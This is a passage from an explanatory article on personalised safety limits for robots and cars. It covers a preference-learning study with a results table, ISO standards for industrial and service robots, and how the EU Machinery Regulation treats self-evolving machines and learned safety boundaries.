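With equal weights, the slow, close pass ranks first. Someone who cares more about distance would put the faster, more distant pass first, and a weight of 0.25 on the distance margin and 1 on the other produces that ranking. The more important margin gets the lower weight because the smallest product of weight and margin determines the score. The pass at 0.4 m ranks last with both sets of weights.

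Karagulle and colleagues tested the method in two simulated driving scenes, one with a stop sign and one with a pedestrian on a crossing. For each scene, they generated 100 drives that followed the rules, arranged in 50 pairs, and four participants chose the drive they preferred in each pair. The software learned from the choices in 35 pairs and predicted those in the other 15. The researchers repeated this with ten random splits and compared the results with those of two standard methods, the Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, which learns a dividing line between two classes.

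For the stop sign, they also simulated 100 drives that broke the rule and checked how often each method ranked a lawful drive above an unlawful one. They ran this check after training on lawful drives alone, and again after adding 50 pairs that each included a violation.

| Measure | Weights within rules | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions, stop sign | 71% | 58% | 66% |
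| Correct predictions, pedestrian | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Chose the lawful drive, trained on lawful drives | 100% | 17% | 15% |
| Chose the lawful drive, violations added | 100% | 94% | 98% |

The 100% follows from the mathematics and would have been the same with any participants. The 17% and 15% are more informative. Random guessing would score 50%, so the standard methods favoured the violations after training on lawful drives. Perhaps participants preferred brisk stops, and the methods extended that preference to cars that don't stop at all. A system that has learned only from safe options can't be trusted to recognise an unsafe one. Adding violations to the training data fixed most but not all of the problem.

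The results on preferences are weaker. Each scene had only four participants, and predictions were worse for people who gave less consistent answers. The researchers note that even 50 pairs could be overwhelming. They tested whether the weights predicted choices between recorded drives, not how passengers felt in a car that used them.

The approach also depends on somebody being able to write the rule. That is feasible for a stop sign, but people can't put a personal sense of "too close" into a formula. Weights also can't forbid anything. A passenger who hates late braking can rank it lower, but the car may still brake late if it finds nothing better. If every available drive breaks some rule, all the scores are negative and the weights do affect which violation ranks as the least bad. A robot could combine the two approaches by applying fixed rules first, then the user's hard limits within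 those rules, and then weighted preferences among the remaining options.

### Standards for robots

Standards and law determine which limits makers must fix, and most assume that the robot's task is settled before anyone uses it. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) identified this assumption as a problem in draft guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that share a workspace with people. Under that guidance, experts assess each task and set limits such as a top speed and a minimum distance. A worker who teaches the robot a new task "on the fly" bypasses the assessment. Even if the worker demonstrates the task safely, the robot may not perform it safely, because its motion can differ from the person's. Eder and colleagues suggested moving part of the assessment to the moment of use, with a monitor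 that blocks any behaviour that violates preset safety requirements, as a fixed outer boundary does.

The current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, makes requirements for functional safety explicit where the previous edition only implied them, according to OEM Magazine. Functional safety is protection that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes near. A factory that relied on a taught boundary to prevent injury would be using it for functional safety.

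An older standard, ISO 13482 from 2014, covers service robots, such as those that help people at home. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The replacement excludes industrial and medical uses, so it won't cover a surgeon's saw. ISO is also drafting common rules for industrial and service robots. The April 2026 working draft of these rules, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots, which is a good reason not to let the fixed boundary depend on the user's judgement.

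### The European Union's machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning.

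"Operator" in this law includes people who install, adjust or repair the machine. An installer can therefore tighten the maker's limits for a particular room but can't loosen them enough to create a hazard. Cosner and colleagues' tuning procedure, in which a user's answers removed margins that the safety proof required, would be hard to reconcile with this rule in a commercial product.

The rule covers only changes that could lead to a hazard, so it doesn't ban personal boundaries. A larger comfort distance is normally fine, but if raising it makes the coffee arm back away at once, the arm may back into somebody. The maker therefore has to check what happens when users tighten a limit, as well as when they loosen one. The law also supports comfort settings indirectly, since it requires makers to minimise operators' discomfort and psychological stress under the intended conditions of use.

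Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must stay within their "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Software-based safety systems in these machines must record data about their safety decisions, and the makers must keep it for a year. A maker who wants owners to teach new tasks will have to define the task and movement space broadly enough to include them, and then show that everything inside it is acceptable.

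The most important question about a taught boundary is whether it counts as a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If a robot uses machine learning to perform such a function, an outside body must assess the product. A learned boundary that is the only thing keeping a knife off someone's arm would probably qualify as a safety function. A learned comfort boundary inside a conventional fixed limit arguably wouldn't, because the fixed limit would still protect the person from injury if the learned boundary failed. Combining the two may therefore spare the maker a difficult certification as well as protect the user.

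It's unclear how much learning makes a machine "self-evolving". A network like SECURE's learns from a person's examples and then stays the same. Intertek (2025), a certification company, thinks the term covers trained models even if they no longer learn in use, but this isn't an official reading. In September 2025, industry groups asked for a delay, partly because they feared people would interpret the provisions differently (*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*, 2025). The date hasn't moved, but in 2026 the European Union decided to add its requirements for high-risk AI in machinery to this regulation, and those additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

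The law excludes many household appliances that other European product laws already cover, probably including robot vacuum cleaners and their no-go zones. It does cover robot mowers, according to *Mähroboter*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute. A mower that learns in use is not allowed to extend its work to the pavement, but the law doesn't affect mowers already in people's gardens.
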